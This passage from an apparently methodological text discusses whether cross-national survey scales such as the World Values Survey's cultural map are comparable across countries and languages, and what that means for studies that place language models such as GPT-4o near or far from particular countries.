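None of the scales in the table passed an exact test of scalar invariance across a wide range of countries. If that ruled out comparing countries, researchers would have to give up most of what they say about language models and national values. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who created the cultural map, argued that it doesn't. In a 2016 reply to Alemán and Woods, they said invariance tests are the wrong way to judge their indices, and in 2021 they and two colleagues extended the argument to cross-cultural surveys in general. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) objected in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, as did Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) replied to both groups in *Against the Mainstream*.

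### Constructs that researchers define

Invariance tests assume a reflective construct, one that causes the answers. Welzel and Inglehart say that their indices are formative, so the researcher defines the construct as a combination of the answers:

$$\text{reflective: } x_j=\tau_j+\lambda_j\theta+\text{error}\qquad\qquad\text{formative: } \theta=\sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here *w* is the weight the researcher gives to an item. Bratt's example of a formative measure is alcohol consumption, which we measure by adding up the beer, wine and spirits a person drinks. The total is meaningful even if beer drinkers avoid wine, and nobody would reject it just because the three were uncorrelated in France.

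In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel calls the underlying idea "compositional substitutability". Two countries may both score 0.6 on an index, one through sexual tolerance and the other through support for free speech. If both scores lead to the same outcomes, such as equally democratic government, Welzel counts them as equivalent.

The critic, Maksim Rudnev, asks in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* how valuing independence in children can make up for intolerance of homosexuality. A middling score could come from strong support for one of the two values or moderate support for both. Rudnev calls the formative approach "authoritarian in nature" because the researcher declares that a concept exists and then treats inconsistent answers in Uganda as a fact about Ugandans. Welzel answers that this objection would rule out all normative theory and stop medicine from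 defining health. That is a fair reply about definitions, but researchers who agree on a definition still have to check that their questions measure it the same way in every country.

Sokolov imagines that the next wave of the World Values Survey leaves out all the questions on one of the four components of emancipative values. Sokolov thinks the way researchers use the index implies that they could still estimate roughly how countries would have scored on that component, and still tell whether emancipative values go with democracy. If so, the components are interchangeable signs of something deeper, which makes the construct reflective. A measure of alcohol consumption, by contrast, would give the wrong total if it left out spirits.

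This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because components can predict one another when they share a cause, such as economic development, even if no underlying value produces them all. Meuleman and colleagues object more modestly that Welzel's side has not given enough theoretical grounds for the formative reading and ignores how hard that reading makes validation. Rudnev adds that Welzel has defended the index with factor analysis, which assumes that an underlying value does produce the components.

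Calling an index formative does not protect it from faults in the questionnaire. The index of emancipative values is a plain average of twelve items, each scored from 0 to 1. If a harsh translation lowers all three choice items by one point on their ten-point scales, the country's index falls by 3/12 × 1/9, or about 0.03, although nobody's views have changed. Sokolov points out that researchers can and generally should test formative measures for comparability too.

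### What averaging removes

Welzel and Inglehart also argue that values form patterns across countries that may be weak or absent among individuals. The components of emancipative values correlate much more strongly across country averages than across individuals. They attribute this difference to random error, such as misread questions and careless answers, which obscures the pattern among individuals but cancels out in national averages.

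Averaging removes random error in individual answers. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of 1,200 people has a standard error of only 0.07. But Sokolov distinguishes this kind of error from errors that affect a whole country, such as a bad translation or a different mode of interview. Averaging does not remove those, however large the sample.

They can also create part of the pattern between countries. Let *r* be the true correlation between country averages on two items, and let a whole-country error affect both items. If the error is unrelated to the true averages and its variance is *v* times theirs, the observed correlation is

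$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{r+v\,r_u}{1+v}$$

where *r*<sub>u</sub> is the correlation between the errors on the two items. With a true correlation of 0.3, errors half as variable as the true averages and an error correlation of 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.5. Sokolov considers such inflation typical, because one fault often affects several similar questions, and his simulations show that it can easily double a correlation. However, if the errors on the two items were unrelated, the observed correlation would fall to 0.2.

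Sokolov also finds a tension within the theory. Welzel and Inglehart hold that prosperity leads to democracy by changing what people value and how they act. If prosperity leads to democracy through individual values, researchers need to be able to compare those values across countries.

Welzel and Inglehart have observed that answers to the scale's questions correlate more strongly in technologically advanced societies, and they take this as a sign that modernisation makes values more coherent. Sokolov replies that surveys may simply work better there. Even in the most developed countries, Cronbach's alpha for the four components does not exceed 0.65. Low coherence elsewhere makes the estimates for those countries less certain, but it does not show that people there hold emancipative values less strongly.

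### The arithmetic of closed answer scales

The best argument on Welzel's side is that the limits of the answer scale can produce non-invariance. Nobody can answer below 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, so in countries where most people reject something completely, answers cluster at 1 and no longer vary with attitudes. Welzel and colleagues call the resulting non-invariance an arithmetic artefact of differences between group averages.

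In an invented example, people in countries A and B answer by the same rule. Their answer on divorce is 5 plus their attitude, their answer on homosexuality is 3 plus their attitude, and anything below 1 becomes 1. Each country has five groups of equal size, and those in B are three points less tolerant than those in A.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 |
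| Answers on divorce | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Average answer on divorce | 5 | 2.2 |
| Slope for divorce | 1 | 0.8 |
| Answers on homosexuality | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Average answer on homosexuality | 3 | 1.2 |
| Slope for homosexuality | 1 | 0.2 |

The slope is how much the answer rises per unit of attitude, so it corresponds to the loading. An ordinary factor analysis would show unequal loadings and reject metric invariance, even though everyone understood the questions the same way.

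*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) reports a similar pattern in real data, for an eight-item scale of how fair people think their society is. In countries where nearly everyone considered the system unfair, such as Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, answers varied little and the factor model fitted badly. Of six groups of countries sorted by how much answers varied, only the group with the most variation reached acceptable scalar invariance. But that group included Britain, New Zealand and the United States, so a shared language may have helped.

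The argument shows only that a failed test may be a false alarm, not that any particular failure is one. Suppose people in country C are exactly as tolerant as those in A, but a harsh translation lowers every answer by three points, with anything that would fall below 1 recorded as 1. Their answers would be identical to those in B.

The argument also does not apply to every failure. Meuleman and colleagues point out that factor models for ordered categories can recover strong correlations between items even when averages lie near the end of a scale. Such models treat a 1 as "1 or lower". Sokolov used an estimator of this kind because nine of the twelve emancipative items have only a few ordered options, and the index still failed. The argument is strongest for the other three, the ten-point choice items. If nearly everyone gives the lowest answer to those items, even a better model has little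 variation from which to estimate correlations.

Fitting such a model also does not make raw averages comparable. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance supports some comparisons of means for continuous answers that it does not support for ordered categories. Suppose the average underlying response is 0 in two countries, and people say yes when their own response exceeds 1. If the standard deviation is 1 in the first country and random error raises it to 1.5 in the second, 16% of people say yes in the first and 25% in the second, and agreement scores use these observed answers.

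The limit at 1 also shrinks differences. In the table, B is three points less tolerant than A, but their average answers differ by only 2.8 points on divorce and 1.8 on homosexuality. A permissive language model would therefore look closer to B than it would on an unlimited scale, which tends to hide part of a Western tilt.

### Links to outside measures

Welzel and Inglehart would judge an index by how well it predicts other things, which methodologists call *nomological validity*. By their account, their value indices explain 60% to 80% of the variation in measures of development, cultural heritage and institutions across about 100 countries, which a meaningless index could hardly do. In the 2023 rejoinder, Welzel and colleagues maintain that non-invariance caused by closed scales does not weaken the predictive power of emancipative values.

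Fischer and colleagues agree that a narrow use of factor analysis on unsuitable data can mislead. But they argue that correlations can fit a theory and still contain systematic bias, drawing on simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and data on the choice items. Meuleman and colleagues add that the check is circular, because correlating country averages with anything already assumes that the averages are comparable.

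A measurement fault can make an index look more valid. Suppose tolerance and national wealth have a true correlation of 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the questionnaire raises a country's score by half a point for every standard deviation of wealth, perhaps because educated respondents find the questions easier to follow. The observed correlation rises to 0.81, so a researcher who judged the index by its correlation with wealth would prefer the faulty version.

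A high correlation can also hide which parts of an index predict the outcome. Sokolov compared emancipative values with an index of effective democracy in the sixth wave. The full values index correlated with democracy at 0.83 and the choice items alone at 0.81, but voice and autonomy correlated with it at less than 0.60. Choice and equality together explained 66% of the variation in democracy, against 69% for the full index. A country could therefore gain points from components that add little to the prediction, which counts against the idea that equal totals have equal consequences.

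Both sides have found that adjusting scores for non-invariance can weaken their correlations with outside measures, but they draw opposite conclusions. When Sokolov used adjusted averages for the choice items, the correlation with effective democracy fell from 0.81 to 0.70, and the one with willingness to fight for one's country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44. He concludes that measurement error had inflated the raw correlations. *The Mismeasure of Culture* found that raw averages on the fairness scale correlated at 0.60 with World Bank measures of good governance, and that alignment weakened the scale's correlations with two of three outside measures. It concludes that alignment had removed real differences between countries.

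A weaker correlation alone cannot show who is right. The alignment result is also a poor test of adjustment in general, because 52% of the parameters still differed between countries, about twice the usual limit for trusting the averages that alignment produces.

Sometimes the disagreement is about what the survey should measure. *The Mismeasure of Culture* describes a dispute over Libya, where an overwhelming majority rejects homosexuality and the law punishes it. Fischer's side considers the survey item on homosexuality biased, because people may be unwilling to endorse something illegal whatever they privately think. Welzel's side sees the law as part of the culture the survey is meant to capture. Researchers can use the item as it stands if they want a language model to match what Libyans say in public, but not if they are studying private convictions.

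### Whether comparison needs invariance at all

Some methodologists with no stake in the cultural map also doubt that comparison requires invariance. In *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) describe non-invariance as an interaction between items and countries, meaning that the difference between two countries varies from item to item. On this view, survey researchers can report an average difference across items, just as medical researchers report a drug's average effect even though it helps some patients more than others.

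Robitzsch and Lüdtke also criticise the usual remedies. Under partial invariance, a comparison of Poland with Germany may rest on different items than a comparison of Poland with Austria. Alignment treats large departures from invariance as outliers, while the usual Bayesian method expects departures to be spread symmetrically around zero. With only a few items, researchers can rarely tell from the data which assumption is right, so the result depends partly on the method they choose. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would rather keep every item and fit a model with equal loadings and intercepts, even though they know the model is wrong. They still want researchers to ensure on non-statistical grounds that translations are equivalent.

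Bratt reports a similar protest by Funder and Gardiner (2024), who call the tone of the invariance literature "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They fear it disadvantages researchers who collect data in several countries compared with those who survey students on their own campus. They also object to treating adjusted scores as the standard for judging simple averages, as Bratt does, because this assumes the adjusted scores are better.

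Bratt's own evidence shows that a scale can pass the test when it shouldn't. In the tenth round of the European Social Survey, during the pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, with no such drop in countries that kept interviewers. The change of mode clearly made the answers less comparable. Yet in the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, alignment flagged 6.9% of the social trust parameters in round ten, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. Round ten also had the lowest share for political trust. The new mode probably lowered all the trust answers together, which the test cannot detect.

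Bratt still wants to keep the tests, because simple averages are sometimes inaccurate. For political trust in Belgium over time, simple and adjusted scores correlated at only 0.79. Judged against the adjusted scores, the simple averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow.

This evidence supports using the test to find problems, rather than letting a pass or failure alone decide whether countries can be compared. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) makes the related criticism that the standard test does not show why invariance fails. The right response depends on the cause, because a bad translation needs correcting, while a real difference in how people connect two issues may be a finding.

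### Four ways to proceed

*Keeping only the comparable items* makes sense when there is independent evidence that the dropped items are faulty, such as a mistranslation, and enough good items remain. Otherwise, dropping items can change what the scale measures. For example, a tolerance scale without its question on homosexuality measures something narrower, and a model's regional gap on it may shrink only because the most contested question was removed.

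Researchers can compare only the countries where the scale holds. This is the cautious choice for a claim about values, but it often excludes the countries that a study of Western bias is about. The conclusion should then cover only the remaining countries, since the excluded ones may well have the largest gaps.

*Adjusted construct means* suit scales with several items, where most items plausibly work alike across countries and the others aren't all biased in the same direction. Different adjustments rest on different assumptions, so reporting at least two is wise. The model's answers also have to be placed on the adjusted scale, using the loadings and intercepts of the language version it answered, because its raw answers and a country's adjusted mean are in different units.

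One option is to keep the scale and estimate how much the violation matters. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* (Oberski, 2014) proposed a measure for this called the EPC-interest (EPC stands for "expected parameter change"). The analyst fits a model with equal loadings and intercepts across countries, then estimates how much the result of interest would change if each equality were dropped. This helps because a scale may fail the test over violations too small to affect the conclusion, and a model that fits closely may still give a badly biased comparison. *Evaluating Measurement Invariance in Categorical Data Latent Variable Models with the EPC-Interest* (Oberski, Vermunt and Moors, 2015) extended the method to categorical answers.

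For example, suppose a model that holds item intercepts equal across countries puts country A 0.6 standard deviations above country B in tolerance. Letting the divorce intercept differ between the countries would reduce the gap to 0.5, but letting the homosexuality intercept differ would reduce it to 0.1. The divorce item hardly affects the comparison, even if the difference in its intercept is statistically significant. The conclusion that A is clearly more tolerant depends on the homosexuality item, so its translation is the one to check.

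The EPC-interest is calculated for one equality constraint at a time, so it misses a fault that all items share. Researchers can calculate how large a shared fault would have to be to explain the whole regional gap, and readers can then judge whether that size is believable.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke also suggest counting non-invariance as another source of uncertainty. A simple way to do this is to treat the items as a sample of those the survey might have used. Suppose a model's signed gap from B exceeds its signed gap from A by 0.5, 2 and 3.5 points on three items. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the standard error is 1.5/√3, or 0.87. With only three items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 5.7, so it includes zero even if each country's sample is huge.

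The last of the four options should be the default for studies of language models, because it keeps all the countries and shows readers which assumption the conclusion depends on. The first three are more useful as checks on it, or when researchers know why the scale failed.

### Distances on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. In Welzel's view, both countries' points are legitimate summaries whether or not the items cohere within Jordan, so the distances are meaningful.

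But his defence does not automatically extend to the model's position. He justifies country scores by their links to wealth, institutions and democracy, and a language model has none of these. He treats two countries with different mixes of answers as equivalent if they show the same outcomes. To justify GPT-4o's position near Finland in the same way, researchers would need to show that it behaves as that position predicts, for example in the advice it gives. Even excellent correlations with outside measures would not validate the distances between scores, because a correlation stays the same when all scores are stretched or shifted.

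According to the critics, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan on the map combines differences in values with differences in measurement, because the tests found that the map's axes are mostly not comparable outside a few Western post-industrial societies. Researchers could cautiously say whether GPT-4o is closer to one of those societies than to another, but its distance from Jordan would show only how much its answers differ from those of Jordanian respondents.

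Under Robitzsch and Lüdtke's position, the comparison would be acceptable if it came with an estimate of how much the result depends on the choice of measures. One way to get that estimate is to recalculate the distance ten times, leaving out a different measure each time.

We can also roughly estimate how large the error could be. Suppose five measures count towards each axis, each with a weight of 0.3 (a plausible but invented figure). If a fault shifts one measure by a third of a standard deviation, the country moves 1.81 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.18 units, along the horizontal axis. If all ten measures were off by that much in the worst directions, the country would move 1.2 units. Jordan would still be at least 2.9 units from GPT-4o, much farther than Finland is. To bring Jordan as close as Finland, the faults would have to average more than one standard deviation across the measures.

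By this estimate, the contrast between Finland and Jordan would remain even if the questionnaire had quite serious faults. But a modest fault in a single measure could reverse the order of the most distant countries, Jordan, Libya and Ghana, because their distances from GPT-4o differ by at most 0.15 units.

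## Checking translations and what questions mean to respondents

The estimate for Jordan was based on a guess that each measure might be off by a third of a standard deviation. Factor models cannot improve that guess if a translation shifts every item on a scale together. For a better figure, researchers have to read the questionnaires, find out how people understood them and, where possible, give similar people different versions.

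### How a team translates a questionnaire

The European Social Survey finishes its questionnaire in English, and each country then translates it using TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Under the *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022), two people separately translate the questionnaire into their mother tongue. Both should live in the country, and at least one should be a trained professional. They then meet a reviewer who knows how to design and translate questionnaires.

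The group discusses every new or changed question, even where the two drafts agree, because both translators may have picked the same poor wording. It gets through only about four or five questions an hour. An adjudicator decides whatever the group cannot settle. The team then tests the questionnaire before fieldwork. Throughout, it records the reasons for its decisions so that later analysts can see which wordings were in doubt. A country that needs the questionnaire in two languages translates each version from English. The Catalan version, for example, must not be translated from the Spanish one, because it could repeat the Spanish translators' mistakes.

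An older check is back-translation, which means translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, say that this no longer fits the research on translation, though they give little detail. A wrong translation can pass this check. For example, a Spanish translator might render "fair" health as *justa*, which means fair in the sense of just. If the back-translator writes "fair", the two English texts match, but respondents get an option that makes no sense. A skilled back-translator may also guess the intended meaning of a clumsy sentence and repair it in the English. Nor can matching English texts show whether the word chosen for "justifiable" sounds harsher to respondents than the English one. Back-translation is still useful for catching a missing phrase or a reversed scale.

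The World Values Survey leaves more to its national teams than the European Social Survey does. Its threshold for translating into a language is also higher, at 15%, compared with 5% of the sample in the European Social Survey. The company cApStAn checks most European Social Survey translations, and researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona assess the version in each country's main language. According to the World Values Survey's description of its seventh wave, its secretariat and data archive monitor the translation work, and each translation must pass several stages of validation before fieldwork.

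The European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* explains that the study used the five-part team method in 2017. Respondents in Europe may therefore have had more carefully prepared questionnaires than respondents elsewhere. If so, translation errors would be larger outside Europe, and this regional pattern could distort a comparison with a language model. This is only a suspicion, because a better procedure does not always produce a better translation.

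The World Values Survey supplies its master questionnaire in Arabic, Russian and Spanish as well as English. Its seventh wave included Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia. If the teams in all seven countries started from the Arabic master, a single badly chosen word could have shifted answers in all of them. Jordan and Libya were the countries furthest from GPT-4o on the cultural map, so the Arabic wording of the ten measures would be a sensible place to start checking.

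### Cases where the wording mattered

Mohler and colleagues describe an analysis of five surveys that asked people in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States to rate their own health. One of the scales had more favourable options than unfavourable ones, and translators had translated its option "fair" inconsistently. This changed the distribution of answers and made them less comparable across countries.

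The sociologist Charles Kurzman raised a similar problem with the World Values Survey in a 2014 *Washington Post* article, "World Values Lost in Translation". As Mohler and colleagues summarise it, many translated terms had different associations from the English ones, and some translations changed from wave to wave, which made it impossible to study trends in certain countries. The University of Michigan's *Inglehart cited in story on perceived translational issues in World Values Survey* reports that Kurzman thought retranslated questions explained at least part of the apparent recent change in several countries' values. It also quotes Inglehart's view that new values emerge when younger generations grow up under very different conditions from older ones.

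A new translation should shift the answers of people of all ages at once, between one wave and the next, while generational change should be gradual and show up mainly as differences between younger and older people. An analyst can therefore check a suspicious jump by breaking down the answers by year of birth and comparing the questionnaires from the two waves. This also matters for studies of language models, because a country's point on the cultural map averages several survey years. If the wording changed between those years, the average would mix answers to different questions.

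Even experts sometimes disagree about whether a translation is wrong. ChinaFile's *Chinese Atheists?* criticised a survey published by Pew for translating "God" as *Shangdi*. The word once referred to a supreme deity in general, but since Jesuit missionaries adopted it in the sixteenth century it has come to mean the God of the Abrahamic religions, especially in Protestant Christianity. Pew replied that it had bought the survey from the firm Horizonkey, which controlled the translation, and that the wording reasonably conveyed the idea of a supreme being. Settling the disagreement requires asking Chinese people who pray at Buddhist or Taoist temples whether they think the question applies to them. The importance of God is one of the ten measures on the cultural map, so how respondents understand the word could change China's position.

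### Whom people count as "most people"

Another of the ten measures is the question of whether most people can be trusted or you need to be very careful in dealing with people. Even when translators get every word right, respondents may picture different people when they read "most people". Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, use the term *radius of trust* for how wide a circle of people respondents imagine.

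They estimated this radius for 51 countries using other World Values Survey questions, about trust in in-groups (familiar people) and out-groups (strangers and people unlike oneself). Respondents were probably thinking of strangers if answers about "most people" went together with trust in out-groups, and of a narrower circle if those answers went together with trust in in-groups. In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, so the standard question broadly measures what researchers intend. But the radius was wider in rich countries and substantially narrower in Confucian ones.

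When the researchers adjusted trust scores for the radius of trust, South Korea fell 18 places in the ranking and Thailand fell 17, according to Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014), a blog post about the study. China and Romania also dropped a long way, while Argentina, Poland and Slovenia gained the most. Huggins (2011), in *Survey*, quoted Welzel as saying of South Koreans, Thais and Chinese that "their trust is extended toward familiar people, but not to strangers".

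An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in two countries, A and B, 90% of people trust those they know and 30% trust strangers. When asked about "most people", 80% of respondents in A and 40% in B think of strangers, and the rest think of people they know. If how people read the question is unrelated to how trusting they are, 42% will say yes in A and 66% in B. B looks more trusting, although trust in each group is the same in both countries.

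The figures are made up, but a large difference between the two kinds of trust is realistic. In *Generalizing Trust*, Welzel and Delhey (2015) found that trust in in-groups is generally high across 76 countries, while trust in out-groups varies greatly. In *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, van Hoorn (2015) used data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries and found a narrower trust radius in more collectivist cultures. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* linked the radius to economic modernisation across 29 European societies. Because the radius seems to vary systematically, errors of this kind would not cancel out in a comparison between Western and non-Western countries.

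In Pew Research Center's surveys, at least half of South Koreans say that most people can be trusted, while in France and Italy more people disagree than agree. A language model that answers that most people can be trusted will therefore match South Koreans more than the French. It would be risky to conclude that the model and South Koreans both express trust in strangers, because the question doesn't specify who "most people" are. The separate questions about familiar and unfamiliar people do, so they are better for this comparison.

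*Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions* describes an experiment that measured the radius more directly than by inferring it from correlations. Half the sample answered the standard question and half answered one about "people in your local area". Everyone then said in their own words who had come to mind. Survey designers call this kind of follow-up *cognitive interviewing* when they use it to test a draft. The European Social Survey used it this way in Austria, Hungary and Britain before its eleventh round. The same follow-up would work for the questions on God and on divorce.

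### Separating language from country

Suppose Germans and French people answer an item differently. For a group *g* answering in language version *l*, we can write the mean answer as

$$\bar{x}_{gl}=\alpha_g+\delta_l$$

where α is what the group would have answered in a reference version and δ is the shift that the language version adds. Comparing Germany with France mixes a difference in α with a difference in δ. Three designs help to separate them.

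*Countries that share a language* can use the same text, so δ is the same for both and cancels out when they are compared. For its eleventh round, the European Social Survey planned German questionnaires in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, French ones in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and Russian ones in Estonia, Israel, Latvia and Lithuania. The texts need not be identical, but teams compare their versions, remove needless differences (such as "What job do you have?" against "What is the title of your job?") and record the differences they keep. Dorer would keep a difference only where two countries use the language differently. Analysts can use the records to find identically worded items, though the same word may still mean different things in Vienna and Berlin.

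*Language groups within one country* share laws, a survey organisation and usually fieldwork dates. Comparing French and German speakers in Switzerland therefore removes many differences between countries, but not cultural differences between the two groups. This comparison works best alongside the first design. If French speakers in France, Belgium and Switzerland all score unusually low on one item, but not on other items about the same attitude, the French wording of that item is the likely cause. If they score low on all of the items, shared culture is just as plausible an explanation as wording.

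With *bilingual respondents*, researchers can run an experiment in which they randomly assign each person to one language version. The two groups then have the same attitudes on average, so the expected difference between their mean answers is δ. If answers on a ten-point item have a standard deviation of 2.5 and 200 people answer each version, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.25. A one-point shift would show up clearly, but a half-point shift would be borderline.

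This design is weaker because bilinguals differ from other respondents. They are often younger, more educated or more urban than people who speak only one of the languages, and they may work out what a clumsy translation means by thinking of the English. Some may also adapt their answers to the people they normally speak that language with. Such adaptation should affect many related items, while a mistranslation should mostly affect one, so including several items on each topic helps tell the two apart.

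### When the model and the people read different texts

Most studies ask the model in English and compare its answer with answers people gave in Arabic, Hindi or Korean. In the divorce example, countries A and B are equally tolerant, but B's translation lowers answers by a point, so a model that answers 8 in English is 1 point from A and 2 points from B.

If researchers give the model B's official questionnaire instead, and it responds to the harsh word as people do, it will answer 7. The gap from B is then 1, the same as from A, because the harsh word shifts the model's answer and the respondents' answers equally. If researchers make their own translation and choose a milder word, the model will answer 8 and the false gap will return. This is the main reason to use the official wording.

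But a model may also answer differently in another language for reasons unrelated to wording. Its training texts in that language may express different opinions, or it may understand the language less well. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri tried to find out how much the answers depend on the translation. They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political views, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. All five are older than the leading models of December 2026. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times, one statement at a time.

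GPT-3.5 moved most between languages. On the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, it scored −5.65 in English, −3.53 in Spanish and −0.87 in French. Newer models moved less, and often in the other direction. On the social axis, where lower numbers are more libertarian, GPT-4o went from −5.28 in English to −7.69 in French. Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. On each axis, four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models changed order when the language was Spanish or French instead of English. Some swaps mean little because the models were nearly tied. For instance, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 apart on the English social axis.

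The researchers then translated the English test again with DeepL, a machine translation program. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version, but the models' answers changed little. For nearly every model and language, average answers to the two versions correlated at between 0.93 and 0.97 across statements. The main exception was GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83. The official versions had produced 13 robust shifts between languages, meaning shifts that did not depend on a handful of statements. With the new translations, 12 of them remained robust and kept their direction. The thirteenth, Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points and was no longer robust.

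The official translations alone therefore cannot explain the differences between languages, but they did affect some results. Six shifts became robust only with the new translations, and Qwen-2.5's economic difference between Spanish and French changed sign, from −0.31 to 1.06. Before looking at any answers, the researchers had flagged ten statements whose meaning changed in the official Spanish version. These accounted for 17% of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social one, and leaving them out did not reverse any robust shift. Rewording the test in every language had larger effects, such as eliminating GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish.

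Results on a different political test, from IDRlabs, also varied by language, but not for the same models or always in the same direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a model has one ideology in English and another in French. Other researchers disagree about how common such shifts are. In their review of earlier work, Helwe and colleagues found that changing the language moved 15 models about two and a half times as far as assigning them a nationality, though the questions were machine-translated. Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences for six models across five Western European languages. None of these studies covers how a model answers the World Values Survey's own text in, say, Arabic.

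### Does the local language bring models closer to people?

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in 12 Asian countries and territories, using Pew surveys about religion. Pew had interviewed people in their own languages, but the public files gave the questions only in English, so the researchers hired translators, about 70% of whom were native speakers. Several translators worked on some of the same questions and agreed well (kappa = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A senior bilingual reviewer settled the cases they could not resolve by discussion.

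This was careful work, but it does not replace the official text. Even with a high kappa, the translators may have agreed on a word that Pew's interviewers never used.

The researchers report that local languages brought the models' answers closer to people's, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. These are the three cases for which they give both, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

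| Model and population | Jensen-Shannon, English | Jensen-Shannon, local | Hellinger, English | Hellinger, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea (Korean) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, barely changed. Each row also pairs a different small model with a different population, so the table cannot show whether Sinhala helps more than Korean. Shankar and colleagues write that gaps sometimes grew in local languages. On this evidence, and that of Durmus and colleagues, asking in the local language is a worthwhile check, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a regional gap.

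### Finding the items that change in translation

An average over many questions can hide large shifts in a few. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for such questions in two translated ability tests, which they gave to over 100 models. The study is from November 2026, but all its models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One test, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. The other, Global MMLU, covers subjects from medicine to the humanities, and the researchers used 400 of its questions in each of seven languages.

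They tested each item for differential item functioning relative to English. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, to correct for the possibility that a whole test may be harder in a language such as Swahili. After this correction, an average of 48.3% of the remaining mathematics items and 31.8% of the remaining Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%.

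The average shift for mathematics was 1.14 on the logit scale. If half the models solve an item in English, a shift of that size towards greater difficulty means about 24% solve it in the other language. Difficulty was more consistent across languages for scientific subjects than for the rest.

These questions have right answers, so the results do not carry over directly to attitudes. A shift may also arise because small models are worse at some languages, and this affects some questions more than others. Still, if translation can change how hard an arithmetic question is, it would be unwise to assume that it leaves a question about God or divorce unchanged. The lesson from Dhar and colleagues is that the problem lies partly in particular items, which researchers can find and retranslate.

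### What to run

Researchers should start with the official wording and answer options used in each country, taken from the survey wave that supplied the human data. If these aren't public, they can ask the survey organisation for them, and if that fails, they should describe the result as based on a substitute translation. Two people who know the language and the country should read every item against the English and mark changes in meaning before anyone sees the model's answers.

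Researchers can then make a second, independent translation from the English and compare the model's answers to the English version, the official translation and the second translation. They need to ask each version several times so that they don't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of language. The table shows how to read some possible average answers to one item.

| English | Official wording | Second translation | What to suspect |
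|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Neither the language nor the wording affects the model |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | The official wording |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | The second translation |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | The language itself, or a fault that both translations share |

Reporting the regional gap separately for each version helps show whether it depends on the translation. If Jordan is further from the model than Finland in all three versions, the choice of translation probably did not create that order. If Jordan is further away only in the English version, a claim about the model's values needs more support.

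Even three identical answers from the model do not rule out a problem with the questionnaire, because people may react to a harsh word that does not affect the model. A small experiment with bilingual respondents is worth paying for on the few items that contribute most to a gap.

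## Correcting for how people use answer scales

An experiment with bilinguals can detect a harsh word in one question, but not a habit that people bring to every question, such as agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. If such a habit is more common in some countries than others, it shifts answers to all the items on a scale together, so invariance tests can miss it too.

### Agreeing, extremes and midpoints

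*Acquiescence* is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. *Extreme responding* is a preference for the endpoints of the scale, and *midpoint responding* is a preference for the middle. Researchers measure each habit as the share of a person's answers, across many questions, that fit the pattern.

Anne-Wil Harzing compared these shares across 26 countries in 2006. As Harzing (2017) recalls in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most often. Northern and western Europeans agreed less than southern Europeans and most Latin Americans. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the middle and seldom the ends, while those in India and Malaysia mostly did the reverse.

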